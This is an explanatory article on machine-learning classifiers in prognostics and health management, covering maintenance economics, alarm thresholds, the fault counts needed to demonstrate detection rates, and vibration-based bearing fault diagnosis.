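# Machine learning in prognostics and health management, and how reliable its classifiers must be

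## What prognostics and health management does and where classifiers enter

Prognostics and health management (PHM) is the branch of engineering that uses sensor data to detect and identify faults in machines, forecast how they will develop and plan maintenance accordingly. Its applications include aircraft engines, wind turbines, factory pumps, railway equipment and batteries. Machine-learning models, which derive their rules from example data rather than from an engineer, now do much of this work. Many of these models are classifiers, which assign each input to a category such as healthy or faulty. A wrong label can lead operators to stop a sound machine or keep a failing one running, so PHM's usefulness depends a good deal on how often the labels are right.

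### Three ways to maintain a pump

In a factory pump that circulates cooling water, a motor turns a shaft that runs in ball bearings, and the bearings wear. The owner can run the pump until it breaks (reactive maintenance), replace the bearings at a fixed interval (preventive maintenance), or measure the pump's condition and service it when the measurements show a need (predictive maintenance). *Economics of Manufacturing Machinery Maintenance* (Thomas and Weiss, 2020), a study for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses these definitions.

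Reactive maintenance costs nothing until something fails. Then a seized pump bearing may also damage the shaft and seal, and halt everything the pump was cooling. Thomas and Weiss see few good uses for the approach. Their main example is the light bulb, because a neighbouring bulb still gives light, a spare is cheap, nothing else breaks and anyone can fit the new one. Reactive maintenance suits a pump with an installed standby better than one without.

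Preventive maintenance is easy to organise because it often needs no instrument but an hour counter. However, the owner pays for labour and bearings before the pump needs them, and the pump is out of service during the work. Many parts also fail at times that have little to do with their age. Entrepreneur's *La IA está cambiando el mantenimiento empresarial*, a magazine article on the challenges that maintenance teams face in 2027, repeats a figure from aviation that only 11% of failures tracked the age of the component. The figure appears to come from a 1978 United Airlines study by Stanley Nowlan and Howard Heap, which counted types of component rather than individual failures. Either way, a fixed schedule is a poor guide to when most parts will fail.

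Predictive maintenance removes some of that waste but requires spending up front on sensors, software and people who can read the results. There is some evidence that the investment pays off. Among plants that did less than half of their maintenance reactively, Thomas and Weiss found that the half that did the most predictive maintenance had 15% less downtime and an 87% lower defect rate than the other half. However, their survey had 85 responses, some of which they had to discard, and the sensors may not explain the difference, because well-run plants may be more likely both to buy sensors and to make fewer defective parts.

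### From a sensor reading to a repair

The ISO standard for condition-monitoring software (2007) divides the processing into six blocks: data acquisition, data manipulation, state detection, health assessment, prognostic assessment and advisory generation. *Machine Learning Approaches for Diagnostics and Prognostics of Industrial Systems* (Su and Lee, 2024), a review of nine public PHM competitions, groups the analytical work into detection, diagnosis, assessment and prognosis. Both follow much the same order, and the pump example can follow it step by step.

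**Measurement.** An accelerometer on the bearing housing records vibration, perhaps 10,000 times a second, which was the sampling rate in a 2023 gearbox competition that Su and Lee cover. Software then condenses the trace into a few informative quantities, known as features. Suppose the outer ring of the bearing has a small pit. Every ball that rolls over it produces a tiny impact, and the geometry of the bearing fixes how often that happens. With *n* balls of diameter *d* on a circle of diameter *D*, a shaft turning *f* times a second and balls that press straight outwards, the impacts come at a rate of

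(*n*/2) × *f* × (1 − *d*/*D*).

Nine balls, a diameter ratio of one fifth and 25 turns a second give 90 impacts a second, so vibration energy at 90 hertz is a useful feature.

**Fault detection.** The next task is to decide whether the pump is healthy or faulty. This is classification with two categories.

**Fault diagnosis.** If something is wrong, the maintenance crew needs to identify the fault, such as a pitted outer ring, an unbalanced impeller or a misaligned shaft. This is classification again, with more categories. In a 2022 competition on rock drills, entrants had to distinguish ten failure modes using data from three pressure sensors. Su and Lee place severity assessment after this step, which can produce a grade (classification) or a continuous health index (regression, or predicting a number).

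The **remaining useful life (RUL)** of a part is the time or number of operating cycles left before it can no longer do its job. Estimating it is usually a regression problem, with an answer such as "40 days". An engineer can also turn it into a classification problem by asking whether the part will fail within the next 30 days. *A Survey of Predictive Maintenance Methods* (2025) covers prognostics both as regression and as classification. The 2025 edition of ISO's standard on prognostics, *Condition monitoring and diagnostics of machine systems*, covers how to estimate RUL and how to assess confidence in the estimate.

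**The maintenance decision.** Someone must then choose a repair date based on the forecast, the available crew, the spare parts and the production plan. This is an optimisation problem, where the aim is to find the schedule with the lowest expected cost that meets the constraints. Jorge Granada, a reliability specialist quoted by Entrepreneur, argues that mathematicians solved this problem decades ago and that an AI model can at best equal their methods. That seems right for the scheduling step itself. But the best schedule for a wrong forecast is still a bad one, so the quality of the decision depends on the earlier classification and regression.

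People usually make the final decision. Two consultants in the same article pose an exercise in which a model gives a critical compressor an 82% chance of failing within 14 days, and each stop costs a million dollars. They say nobody can know yet whether to stop it, because the database doesn't include the order due on Friday or the quirks known only to a technician with twenty years' experience.

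### Scores, thresholds and errors

A classifier usually produces a score, say between 0 and 1, and labels the equipment faulty if the score is above a chosen threshold and healthy if it is below. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed faults.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 pumps, 20 have a developing fault, so the prevalence (the share of cases with a fault) is 2%. With the threshold at 0.5, the classifier flags 16 of the 20 faulty pumps and 49 of the 980 healthy ones. Its missed detection rate (the share of faulty cases it labels healthy) is 20%, and its false alarm rate (the share of healthy cases it labels faulty) is 5%. With the threshold lowered to 0.3, the classifier might flag 19 of the faulty pumps and 196 of the healthy ones. The missed detection rate would then fall to 5% and the false alarm rate would rise to 20%.

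Neither rate depends on prevalence, but the share of the maintenance crew's alarms that are real does. The crew receives 65 alarms at the higher threshold, about a quarter of them real, and 215 at the lower one, fewer than a tenth of them real. WEG, a Brazilian maker of electric motors, had a similar problem when it filled its equipment with sensors. According to Entrepreneur, alerts multiplied until the company's analysts became the bottleneck, and WEG brought in AI to correlate and rank the alerts.

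Accuracy is also a misleading measure when faults are rare. In a 2022 competition on circuit-board production, 95% of the solder-paste inspection data came from healthy cases. A program that labelled everything healthy would have been 95% accurate on those data while finding no defects.

Engineers use the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve to compare classifiers without first fixing a threshold. It plots the detection rate, which is one minus the missed detection rate, against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold. In the pump example, two points on the curve are 80% detection at 5% false alarms and 95% detection at 20%. The area under the curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty pump gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for one that guesses. However, AUROC averages over thresholds that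 no plant would use, and when faults are rare, a classifier with a high AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms. The choice of threshold depends on the consequences of each kind of error.

### From vibration limits to learned models

The oldest classifiers in the field were vibration limits read from a chart. In 1939 the American engineer T. C. Rathbone published a guide that graded machines by how strongly they vibrated, and in 1974 ISO issued limits for each class of machine. The ISO standard rated a small motor unacceptable if its vibration exceeded 4.5 millimetres per second. A fixed limit like this is a classifier with one feature and a threshold set by hand. It is inexpensive and anyone can check it, but it doesn't account for whether the motor is running at half or full load, and it doesn't show which part is at fault.

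Engineers tried to supply what was missing by writing down what specialists knew. In the early 1980s General Electric built a system of if-then rules for troubleshooting diesel-electric locomotives, drawn largely from one veteran engineer. Others used equations from physics to predict how a crack lengthens under repeated load or how a healthy engine should respond to its controls, and looked for departures from the prediction. Su and Lee describe physics-based methods as the historical mainstay of PHM. These methods drew on insight into materials and failure mechanisms, but they were hard to scale up and did not account well for the variability of machines in service.

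With enough data, engineers could train a model instead of writing every rule or equation. Two types of neural network became especially common. A convolutional network slides small learned filters along a signal, so it can detect the same pattern wherever it occurs. A recurrent network reads a signal one step at a time and keeps a memory of earlier steps, which suits it to tracking gradual wear. *General Value Functions for Remaining Useful Life and Failure-Mode Prediction* (2026) cites a 2017 conference paper that used a recurrent design, the long short-term memory network, to predict RUL. More recently, researchers have started testing large general-purpose models on the same tasks, as in *PHM-Bench* (2025).

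The older methods are still used. In a 2021 competition on a production line that tests electrical fuses, entrants had 70 training samples to cover eight failure modes, with about a tenth of the data missing. The winning team used decision trees, which split cases by a sequence of simple questions, and another team entered hand-written rules. These were natural choices with so few examples. Faults are rare because people maintain machines to prevent them, so failure data are scarce in most places where a model would be useful.

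### Where it is in use, and how widely

Airlines and engine makers track temperatures, pressures and vibration from flight to flight. Helicopter operators adopted vibration monitoring after a series of fatal accidents. Wind-farm operators monitor gearboxes and bearings that are expensive to reach, and process plants monitor pumps, compressors and filters. Railways monitor point machines, which move the rails at junctions and can show signs of wear before a failure blocks the line. For batteries, the usual task is to estimate how many charging cycles remain before capacity falls below a set share of its original value, often 80%.

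It is harder to establish how common all this was in 2026, because companies that sell maintenance tools or software paid for most of the surveys. One survey found that predictive maintenance doubled in a year, from 9% to 18%. Entrepreneur credits the figure to the polling firm Censuswide and presents it as evidence of the method's benefits, but the survey measured uptake, and its sponsor was Fluke, which sells condition-monitoring equipment. Fluke (2026) reported in May that Censuswide had questioned about 600 people at manufacturers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany. Reactive maintenance stayed at 36%, while what Fluke calls proactive maintenance fell from 55% to 45%. The three shares add up to roughly 100% in each year, so they probably divide maintenance by main approach rather than count the firms with any predictive programme.

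By contrast, Electrical Times' *Predictive Maintenance Adoption More Than Doubles as UK Manufacturers Prioritise Digital Maturity* (2026) reports that among British respondents, predictive maintenance rose from 9% to 22% and reactive maintenance fell from 42% to 26%. If the overall reactive share did not change, it must have risen in at least one of the other two countries, unless the mix of respondents changed. In TechRadar's *Why industrial AI is adopting faster than it’s working*, Fluke's president concedes that plants are adopting new methods without fully replacing the old ones.

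The figure was higher in a 2025 survey by MaintainX, a maintenance-software company, in which 27% of maintenance professionals reported using predictive maintenance, 18% condition-based maintenance and 71% preventive maintenance. Respondents could evidently give more than one answer, so these percentages are not directly comparable with Fluke's.

Figures for "AI in maintenance" are higher still, but they measure something different. In MaintainX's *The State of Industrial Maintenance 2026* (2026), a survey of 2,234 maintenance and operations leaders in the United States and Canada, 58% of teams used AI. UpKeep (2026), another software vendor, reported two-thirds in October. But *AI Goes Mainstream on the Factory Floor*, by MaintainX's chief executive (Turlica, 2026), lists the leading uses among the company's respondents as data analytics, knowledge capture, root cause analysis, work-order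 scheduling and help with repairs. A team that asks a chatbot to summarise a manual may well count as using AI. In the MaintainX survey, 45% of respondents had as much unplanned downtime as the year before and 34% had more, but these figures combine teams that use AI with teams that do not, so they cannot show whether AI helped.

Public bodies have no product to sell, but their numbers are old. NIST's *Research Suggests Significant Benefits to Investing in Advanced Machinery Maintenance* reports a small survey by Thomas and Weiss, with cost estimates for 2016, in which maintenance was on average 17.3% predictive, 31.8% preventive and 45.7% reactive. The predictive share is close to Fluke's 18% a decade later, which is a reason to be cautious about the doubling. Eurostat found that 29% of EU enterprises with ten or more people used internet-connected devices in 2021, and that 24% of those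 used them to monitor the condition of equipment. That is about 7% of enterprises, though the base includes many offices and shops with little machinery to monitor. Predictive maintenance in manufacturing is probably still a minority practice, at around a fifth to a quarter on the vendors' own numbers. The share that relies on a learned classifier must be smaller, since using a fixed vibration limit also counts as predictive maintenance.

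## Deciding how often the classifier may be wrong

An operator who knows how much a false alarm and a missed fault each cost can calculate the best alarm threshold with simple algebra. Showing that a classifier meets a required error rate is much harder because it requires examples of real faults, which are rare in well-maintained machines.

### From costs to a threshold

Suppose a pump's latest readings imply a probability *p* that it has a fault. Let C_false be the cost of a false alarm, typically a needless inspection, and let C_miss be the extra cost of missing a fault compared with catching it. Raising an alarm risks an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × C_false, and staying silent risks *p* × C_miss. The alarm is the cheaper choice when the second figure is larger, which rearranges to

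*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If an inspection costs $5,000 and a missed failure costs $495,000 more than one caught in time, the threshold is 5,000/500,000, or 1%. The operator should therefore inspect a pump even if it is almost 99% likely to be healthy. Much classification software uses a threshold of 50% by default, which is right only if the two errors cost the same.

The formula works only if the score is a true probability, meaning that about 1% of the pumps with a score of 0.01 are faulty. Many classifiers' scores are not true probabilities. Engineers often make up for scarce failure data by training on a set in which half the cases are faulty. If only one machine in 1,000 has a fault in service, a score of 0.9 from such a model corresponds to a fault probability of about 0.9%, which is just too low to justify the inspection.

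The costs also vary between machines and from week to week. A pump with an installed standby has a lower C_miss than one without, and therefore a higher threshold. Forecasts of remaining useful life have a similar asymmetry, since overestimates usually do more harm than underestimates, and some scoring rules penalise them more heavily. Where a missed fault could kill people, engineers seldom put a price on it. Instead, they set a minimum detection rate and then reduce false alarms as far as that rate allows.

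### Ten false alarms for each real one

Suppose a company uses a classifier to monitor 1,000 machines, one of which is faulty. The classifier detects 99% of faults and wrongly flags 1% of healthy machines. On average it flags 0.99 faulty machines and 9.99 healthy ones, so a flagged machine has only a 9% chance of being faulty.

Inspecting a flagged machine still saves money on average, because 9% is well above the 1% threshold. With the same costs as before, inspecting the 11 or so flagged machines costs about $55,000, and the chance of a missed failure adds an expected $5,000. Without monitoring, the company would expect to lose $500,000, and inspecting all 1,000 machines would cost $5 million. On cost alone, the company could accept up to 99 false alarms for each real one.

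The maintenance crew may lose patience, since ten of every 11 inspections find nothing. In *Evaluation of Gear Condition Indicator Performance on Rotorcraft Fleet*, Antolick, Branning and colleagues studied US Army helicopters with health and usage monitoring systems (HUMS), which record vibration and usage to reveal developing faults. They write that false alarms do not make the aircraft less safe but do reduce the savings and crews' trust in the readings. This is their judgement as engineers who worked with the fleet, and they did not measure how crews responded. If distrust led the crew in the example to inspect only half of the flagged machines, with no way to tell which alarms were real, the expected cost would rise from $60,000 to $280,000. A threshold higher than the formula suggests may therefore be sensible if it keeps crews responding to alarms.

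There is better evidence that engineers turn the sensitivity down. *Constant False Alarm Rate (CFAR) Autotrend Evaluation Report* (Wade, Pipe and Krick, 2011) compares the fixed vibration thresholds on Apache helicopters with software that adapts its thresholds to each data stream. The fixed thresholds caught nine faults and missed 27, with one false alarm. The evaluators attribute most of these misses to thresholds that engineers had set artificially high to keep false alarms acceptable, though they also mention gear indicators that had no threshold. The software's developer took part in the trial. A fault counted only if one of the two methods had flagged it, so the fixed thresholds may have missed others.

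During the same trial, data from the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies power on the ground, repeatedly set off false alarms. The evaluators stopped processing these data and left them out of the performance figures. That was reasonable in a software trial, but an operator who did the same in service would detect no faults in that unit.

A less sensitive indicator can also look more accurate because it raises fewer false alarms. Antolick and colleagues examined an indicator called FM4, which removes the vibration expected from a healthy gear and measures how spiky the remainder is. They recalculated 96 known false alarms with four versions of FM4. Three versions each repeated at least 94 of the false alarms, and the fourth repeated 66. But the fourth version also detected none of the damaged gears, whereas the others each detected two. Antolick and colleagues call 66 out of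 96 a 69% false positive rate, which is misleading because all 96 cases were selected for being false alarms. The share of all healthy gearboxes that would trigger an alarm could be far lower.

### Waiting for another reading

An engineer can reduce false alarms without moving the threshold by waiting for a second high reading. If each reading from a healthy machine has a 1% chance of crossing the threshold, and the readings are independent, the chance that two in a row cross it is 1 in 10,000. Among the 999 healthy machines, the expected number of false alarms falls from ten to 0.1. The detection rate also falls, because both readings from a faulty machine must now be high. A 99% rate falls only to 98%, but an 80% rate falls to 64%.

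A more forgiving rule asks for *M* high readings out of the last *N*. If each reading is high with probability *q*, the rule raises an alarm with a probability equal to the sum, for *k* from *M* to *N*, of

(*N* choose *k*) × *q*^*k* × (1 − *q*)^(*N* − *k*).

A two-out-of-three rule raises detection from 80% per reading to 90% and cuts the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.03%, but it requires waiting for more data.

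Wade and colleagues used this kind of rule. To help the Apache software detect smaller changes, they raised the share of readings that could cross its first threshold from 3% to 7%. To compensate, they required six high readings out of seven instead of five. If readings were independent, the old rule would have produced about three false alarms per 100,000 opportunities at the new setting, above their limit of one. The stricter rule would produce fewer than one per million.

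The results were much less impressive than that. After tuning, the evaluators judged 367 of the 411 detections true and 33 false, and could not resolve the other 11, so between 8% and 11% were false. False alarms typically came from stretches of data in which neighbouring readings were unusually correlated and many values seemed to repeat.

Correlation between readings removes much of the benefit of requiring two high ones. If two readings each have a probability *q* of being falsely high and a correlation of ρ, both are falsely high with probability *q*² + ρ*q*(1 − *q*). With *q* at 1% and ρ at 0.5, that is about 0.5%, or about fifty times the probability for independent readings. The company with 1,000 machines would then get about five false alarms instead of 0.1.

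Such correlations are common because many causes of a false reading persist from one reading to the next. *Aeronautical Design Standard 79-A Handbook For Conditioned Based Maintenance Systems* (Cruce and Lewis, 2010), a summary of the US Army's handbook, gives the example of a shaft installed out of line, which can produce a reading close to that of a bearing fault. Ten more readings from the same accelerometer would repeat the mistake. A different kind of sensor, such as a detector that catches metal particles in the oil, is more useful as confirmation because it is less likely to be wrong for the same reason.

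The fault must also develop slowly enough to leave time to wait. *Summary of U.S. Army Seeded Fault Tests for Helicopter Bearings* (Prinzinger and Rickmeyer, 2016) describes a bearing from a swashplate, the part that passes the pilot's control inputs to the rotor. The bearing ran on a test rig for about 200 hours with only a thin film of grease, then overheated over roughly five hours. For another bearing on the same helicopter, the Army has crews download and review the data every 25 hours. At that interval, the swashplate bearing could have gone from normal readings to failure between two reviews, without a single alarm.

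### How many faults it takes to show a detection rate

If a classifier detects 90% of faults, the chance that it detects all of *n* independent faults is 0.9^*n*. For 29 faults that is 4.7%. A classifier with a detection rate of 90% or lower would therefore have less than a 5% chance of a perfect score, and an engineer who sees 29 out of 29 can claim at least 90% detection with 95% confidence. In general, the number of faults needed with no misses is

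*n* = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(detection rate),

rounded up. One miss raises the number considerably.

| Detection rate to show | Confidence | Faults needed, no misses | Faults needed, one miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 22 | 38 |
| 90% | 95% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 95% | 299 | 473 |

The same formula applies to false alarms, with healthy machines in place of faulty ones. It takes about 30,000 independent healthy cases without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is no higher than one in 10,000.

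Each fault counts as one case, however many readings it produces. One of the bearings that Prinzinger and Rickmeyer describe produced 5,335 data points, and treating them as separate cases would greatly overstate the evidence. It could also cause data leakage if some of them were used for training. Small samples can also make a good result look better established than it is. In the helicopter gear study, an indicator called the sideband index responded to 13 of 14 damaged gears, or 93%. With 95% confidence, this shows only that the detection rate is at least about 70%.

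The Army asked for 90% detection with 90% confidence before a monitoring system could replace scheduled maintenance. For the swashplate bearing, that required 22 faulty bearings and 22 without a serious fault for each way the bearing can fail. Engineers would take each one apart to confirm its condition. A single wrong classification would raise the number needed from 22 to 38.

Prinzinger and Rickmeyer estimate how long it would take to collect the 22 examples. Units sent back the swashplate for bearing faults about 36 times a year, and 98% of the helicopters had monitoring, which leaves 35 usable returns a year. Of 14 bearings that engineers had already dismantled, three were bad enough to need immediate replacement. Prinzinger and Rickmeyer put this share at 14%, which gives five badly worn bearings a year. They planned to get ten of the 22 from test rigs and the other 12 from the fleet,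 so the wait would be about 2.5 years, or six years if an indicator could detect only one of the two failure modes. But three out of 14 is 21%, which shortens the wait to about 1.6 years, or 3.2 for a single failure mode. That is still a long time for one part on a large fleet that already had the sensors. A factory with six compressors of the same type could wait decades for 22 examples of one fault.

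### What seeded faults and simulations can add

Engineers can collect more fault data by running seeded-fault tests, in which they damage a part on purpose, run it on a rig and record the sensor readings. They know what they did to the part and when, they can take it apart afterwards, and a failure doesn't endanger anyone in flight.

But damaging a part does not guarantee a fault. Prinzinger and Rickmeyer report on ten deliberately damaged hanger bearings, which support the shaft that drives a helicopter's tail rotor. Technicians had cut grease seals, removed grease, added sand, machined a small pit into a raceway or corroded the metal with salt water. Some of the bearings then ran for 1,500 hours. At the end, engineers rated eight of the ten fully functional. The other two, both corroded with salt water, needed immediate replacement, though a third bearing corroded the same way was among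 the eight. The programme produced very few faults for testing a classifier, but it showed how much abuse the bearings could take, and the Army used some of the results to extend their service life by 500 hours.

The Army's analysts had data on 22 hanger bearings from rigs and aircraft, but only three were faulty. To make up for the small number, they used the size of each reading, which carries more information than a hit or miss. The faulty bearings read 40, 48 and 49 on an indicator called dual-band energy. The analysts fitted a Weibull distribution, a curve often used for failure data, to those three values and calculated that a threshold of 31.91 would detect 90% of faulty bearings with 90% confidence. The hit-or-miss formula would have required 22 faulty bearings, so most of the apparent evidence comes from assuming that the curve has the right shape.

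One of the 19 healthy bearings also had a dual-band energy of 49, so no threshold on that indicator could have separated the healthy bearings from the faulty ones. A second indicator, bearing energy, did separate them, with every faulty bearing above 10 and every healthy one below 5. But the analysts could not fit a Weibull curve to bearing energy, so they based the threshold on dual-band energy.

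Rigs also leave out much of what happens in service, such as weather, changing loads and vibration from neighbouring parts. FM4 had worked well on test stands where engineers had damaged a single gear tooth, but on real Apache gearboxes with worn and pitted gears, the best versions detected two out of 11. A seeded-fault test is better at showing that a classifier can't detect a particular kind of damage than at showing that it will detect that damage in the fleet.

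An engineer can simulate a gearbox 299 times overnight, varying the crack length, load and noise level each time, and find combinations that the classifier misses. But the runs all share the model's equations, so they are not 299 independent faults. If the model leaves out the way a real crack changes the vibration, every run will too. Detecting the crack in all 299 runs would then support a claim of 99% detection only for simulated cracks.

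### Published targets and what they leave open

The best-known numerical targets in the field come from the Army handbook ADS-79. According to Cruce and Lewis, version ADS-79A set targets of at least 90% detection for early-stage faults and at most a 5% false alarm rate. It also called for estimates of remaining useful life to be at least 90% accurate, which leaves open how close an estimate must be to count as accurate.

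The handbook's test for these targets was fairly lenient. A monitoring system needed at least three confirmed detections of each failure mode before the Army would consider using it in place of scheduled overhauls. By the hit-or-miss formula, three detections out of three show only that the detection rate is at least 37%, with 95% confidence. The handbook's rationale was instead that three cases are enough to reveal a fault that moves the signal three standard deviations from its average. That may be true of a large, consistent change, but it does not show how many faults produce such a change. The later Army plan, with 22 bearings per failure mode, provides a much stronger test.

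For the next version, ADS-79B, Wade and colleagues give a false-positive limit of 10%, depending on how critical the failure is. They give the limit for missed faults as one in a million in one place and 10% in another. Demonstrating the one-in-a-million rate by counting would take about three million faults without a miss, which nobody could collect, so a requirement that strict has to rest on analysis and independent safeguards. The U.S. Army's *ADS-79D-HDBK, Aeronautical Design Standard* (2013) replaced both versions, and another revision followed in 2016, so these figures are the Army's targets from around 2010 and may not be current.

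A percentage for false alarms also means little unless we know what it is a percentage of. Wade and colleagues compared the 10% limit with the share of alerts that were false. In the example with 1,000 machines, wrongly flagging 1% of the healthy ones makes 91% of the alerts false. To cut that share to 10%, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one in 9,000 healthy machines.

The false-alarm rate per sensor also differs from the rate per aircraft. The monitoring system on the Army helicopter used 18 vibration channels. If each channel had a 1% chance of a false alarm per flight, independently of the others, 17% of flights would have at least one false alarm. To keep the rate for the whole aircraft at 1%, each channel's rate would have to be about 0.06%.

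Dividing a target equally like this ignores the fact that some parts fail more often and cost more to inspect. Esperon-Miguez, John and Jennions, in *Uncertainty of performance requirements for IVHM tools according to business targets*, propose starting from the savings that the operator wants and working back to the errors that each tool may make. They draw a tree of what can happen when a part fails. A long-range forecast may allow a planned replacement. If it doesn't, a short-range forecast may still catch the problem between missions, and after that a diagnostic tool may at least identify the failed part. Each branch has a probability, a cost and a repair time. For a diagnostic tool on its own, the expected cost per flying hour is

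*P*F × [(1 − *P*FN) × *C*D + *P*FN × *C*FN] + (1 − *P*F) × *P*FA × *C*FA,

where *P*F is the chance that the part fails, *P*FN the missed detection rate and *P*FA the chance of a false alarm. *C*D, *C*FN and *C*FA are the costs of a diagnosed failure, an undiagnosed one and a false alarm. A similar equation gives the repair time.

Their example uses made-up but realistic figures for a part that fails every 250 flying hours. A failure costs £1,320 without a diagnosis and £1,022 with one, and a false alarm costs £330. The operator wants to cut maintenance cost by 15% and maintenance time by 40%. With no false alarms, the tool could miss about a third of failures and still meet these targets. If it missed 10%, it could raise only about one false alarm every 1,200 flying hours. A 5% chance of a false alarm in each flying hour would cost about £16 an hour, three times the original maintenance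 cost of the part, but a 5% chance per overhaul might be acceptable.

These limits are based on fixed values for every cost and repair time. Esperon-Miguez and colleagues also allow for variation in the costs and in the tool's performance, and require 95% confidence of achieving the savings. The tool's average performance must therefore be better than the target, because a tool that only just met the target on average would miss it about half the time.

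## Building models that diagnose faults and estimate remaining life

A model can meet a strict error target only if its inputs contain enough information about the fault. For rotating machines, much of that information comes from physics, because engineers can calculate in advance how often a damaged bearing will produce impacts. Estimating remaining life is harder, since it usually requires records of machines that ran until they failed.

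### Finding a bearing fault in a vibration signal

A digital recording captures frequencies only up to half its sampling rate, so 10,000 readings a second cover vibration up to 5,000 Hz. Faster vibration would show up as a false lower frequency, so a filter has to remove it before sampling. Longer recordings can distinguish closer frequencies, about 1 Hz apart with one second of data and about 10 Hz apart with a tenth of a second. The sampling rate needed varies widely between machines. In the competitions that Su and Lee review, the fuse-testing line was sampled once every ten seconds and the rock drill 50,000 times a second.

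The next step is to calculate where a fault should appear. The formula for the pump's bearing covered a pit in the outer ring, with balls that press straight outwards. With the same symbols and a contact angle φ, the impact rates for the two rings are

outer ring: (*n*/2) × *f* × (1 − (*d*/*D*) cos φ)

inner ring: (*n*/2) × *f* × (1 + (*d*/*D*) cos φ).

The contact angle φ is the tilt of the line along which the balls press on the rings. With nine balls, a diameter ratio of 0.2, a contact angle of zero and a 30 Hz shaft, a pit in the outer ring causes 4.5 × 30 × 0.8 = 108 impacts a second, and a pit in the inner ring causes 4.5 × 30 × 1.2 = 162.

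The difference comes from the motion of the balls, which travel around this bearing 12 times a second. Nine balls therefore pass a fixed point on the outer ring 108 times a second. The inner ring turns with the shaft and gains 18 turns a second on the balls, so a point on it passes 9 × 18 = 162 balls a second. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (Kim, 2026) gives very similar fault frequencies, 107.3 and 162.1 Hz at 1,796 turns a minute, for a real bearing in a widely used test collection from Case Western Reserve University (CWRU).

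Looking for 108 Hz in the ordinary spectrum often fails because each impact makes the bearing and its housing ring at their natural frequencies, typically thousands of hertz, and 108 Hz is only the rate at which the bursts repeat. In one CWRU recording that Kim reproduces, 99% of the vibration energy was above 1,500 Hz and 0.2% was below 500 Hz, where both fault frequencies lie.

Envelope analysis recovers the repetition rate of the bursts. First, a filter keeps only the frequency band in which the housing rings. The Hilbert transform then produces a copy of the signal, x̂, shifted by a quarter of a cycle. The envelope, √(x² + x̂²), tracks the height of the bursts without the ringing inside them. A Fourier transform of the envelope shows how often the bursts come. In Kim's recording, the envelope spectrum has a peak at 108.4 Hz that is 23.5 times as strong as its surroundings. The 1% gap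 from the calculated frequency is normal because real balls slide a little as well as roll. *HUST bearing* (2023), which presents another public dataset, reports clear peaks at the fault frequencies for damaged bearings and none for a normal one.

The pattern around a peak also helps identify the damaged part. A pit in the inner ring moves in and out of the zone that carries the load, so its impacts grow and fade once per turn. *Optimized Spectral Fault Receptive Fields for Diagnosis-Informed Prognosis* (2025) explains how this puts smaller peaks on either side of the main one, at 132 and 192 Hz in this example. A damaged ball strikes both rings each time it spins, so a ball spinning 72 times a second, as in this example, gives a peak at 144 Hz. *Pattern Recognition of Bearing Faults using Smoother Statistical Features* (2015) shows such a peak at twice the spin rate, with side peaks spaced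 at the rate at which the balls circle the bearing.

At this point an engineer could write a simple classifier by hand. *Fault Diagnosis of Rolling Element Bearings with a Spectrum Searching Method* (2015) identifies an inner-race or outer-race fault by which frequency dominates. Ball faults are harder to identify because their strongest components often coincide with those of the races. In the example bearing, three times the ball's spin rate and twice the outer-race frequency are both 216 Hz. A healthy bearing can also show some activity at the fault frequencies throughout its life, so a reading is most useful when compared with earlier ones from the same machine.

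A learned classifier can combine this evidence. Its input might be the envelope's strength at 108, 144 and 162 Hz and their multiples, plus general measures such as the overall vibration level and the kurtosis. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the signal's deviation from its mean, divided by the square of its variance. It is 3 for ordinary random noise and higher for a signal with sharp spikes. A common classifier is the random forest, which trains many decision trees on different samples of the data and combines their votes.

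A bearing's fault frequencies change with shaft speed. *An interpretable deep learning method for bearing fault diagnosis* (2023) avoids this by measuring frequency in impacts per turn of the shaft. For its example bearing, an outer-ring fault is always at 3.6 and an inner-ring fault at 5.4.

### Hand-made features or the raw signal

Until deep learning spread in the 2010s, most machine-learning diagnosis relied on features that engineers had chosen (Li, Wang and Sun, 2023, *ChatGPT-Like Large-Scale Foundation Models for Prognostics and Health Management*). A convolutional network can instead work directly from the raw vibration signal. Its learned filters can replace the band-pass filter used in envelope analysis, and later layers can detect how often a burst repeats. The engineer then needs neither the bearing's dimensions nor a theory of the fault, and the network may find patterns that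 no formula covers. But the network has to learn from examples what the formula would already provide, and it may learn quirks of the recordings rather than signs of the fault.

Hand-engineered features have worked well where labelled data are scarce. The winners of the 2022 circuit-board competition covered in Su and Lee's review used such features with boosted decision trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones.

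In *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler*, Chen, Zeng and Barros (2026) had AI coding agents build models for 24 public PHM datasets, then tested the models on machines or operating conditions absent from the development data. Only six of the strongest agent's 58 designs used a neural network. When the agent rebuilt its designs without neural networks or combinations of several models, the average share of a simple baseline's error that they removed fell only from 44.2% to 42.6%. The agents had two hours for each task, which may have favoured methods that train quickly.

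Generic features are enough for some machines but not others. Chen and colleagues also tried software that automatically searches standard models. On the CWRU bearings, adding generic signal features raised its score from 0 to above 90. On a hydraulic rig, a gearbox and two other bearing datasets, it still scored below 15, while the strongest agent scored between 21 and 100. Choosing features to suit the particular machine seems to matter more than whether the classifier is a neural network.

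Engineers can also use both kinds of input. The model in *Physics-Informed Multimodal Bearing Fault Classification under Variable Operating Conditions using Transfer Learning* (2025) combines envelope features at the calculated fault frequencies with features that a network learns from the raw signal.

### Detecting a fault without examples of one

Many machines have years of healthy data and no recorded failures. For these machines, engineers can train a model of normal behaviour, which predicts the next reading from the load, the speed and earlier readings. The residual is the actual reading minus the prediction. It should stay near zero while the machine is healthy and grow when something changes.

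With several sensors, the residuals need combining into one number. Simply adding them up would ignore that some sensors are noisier than others and that some move together. The Mahalanobis distance allows for both. If **r** is the list of residuals, **μ** their average on healthy data and **Σ** their covariance matrix, which records how much each varies and how they vary together, the squared distance is

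*D*² = (**r** − **μ**)ᵀ **Σ**⁻¹ (**r** − **μ**).

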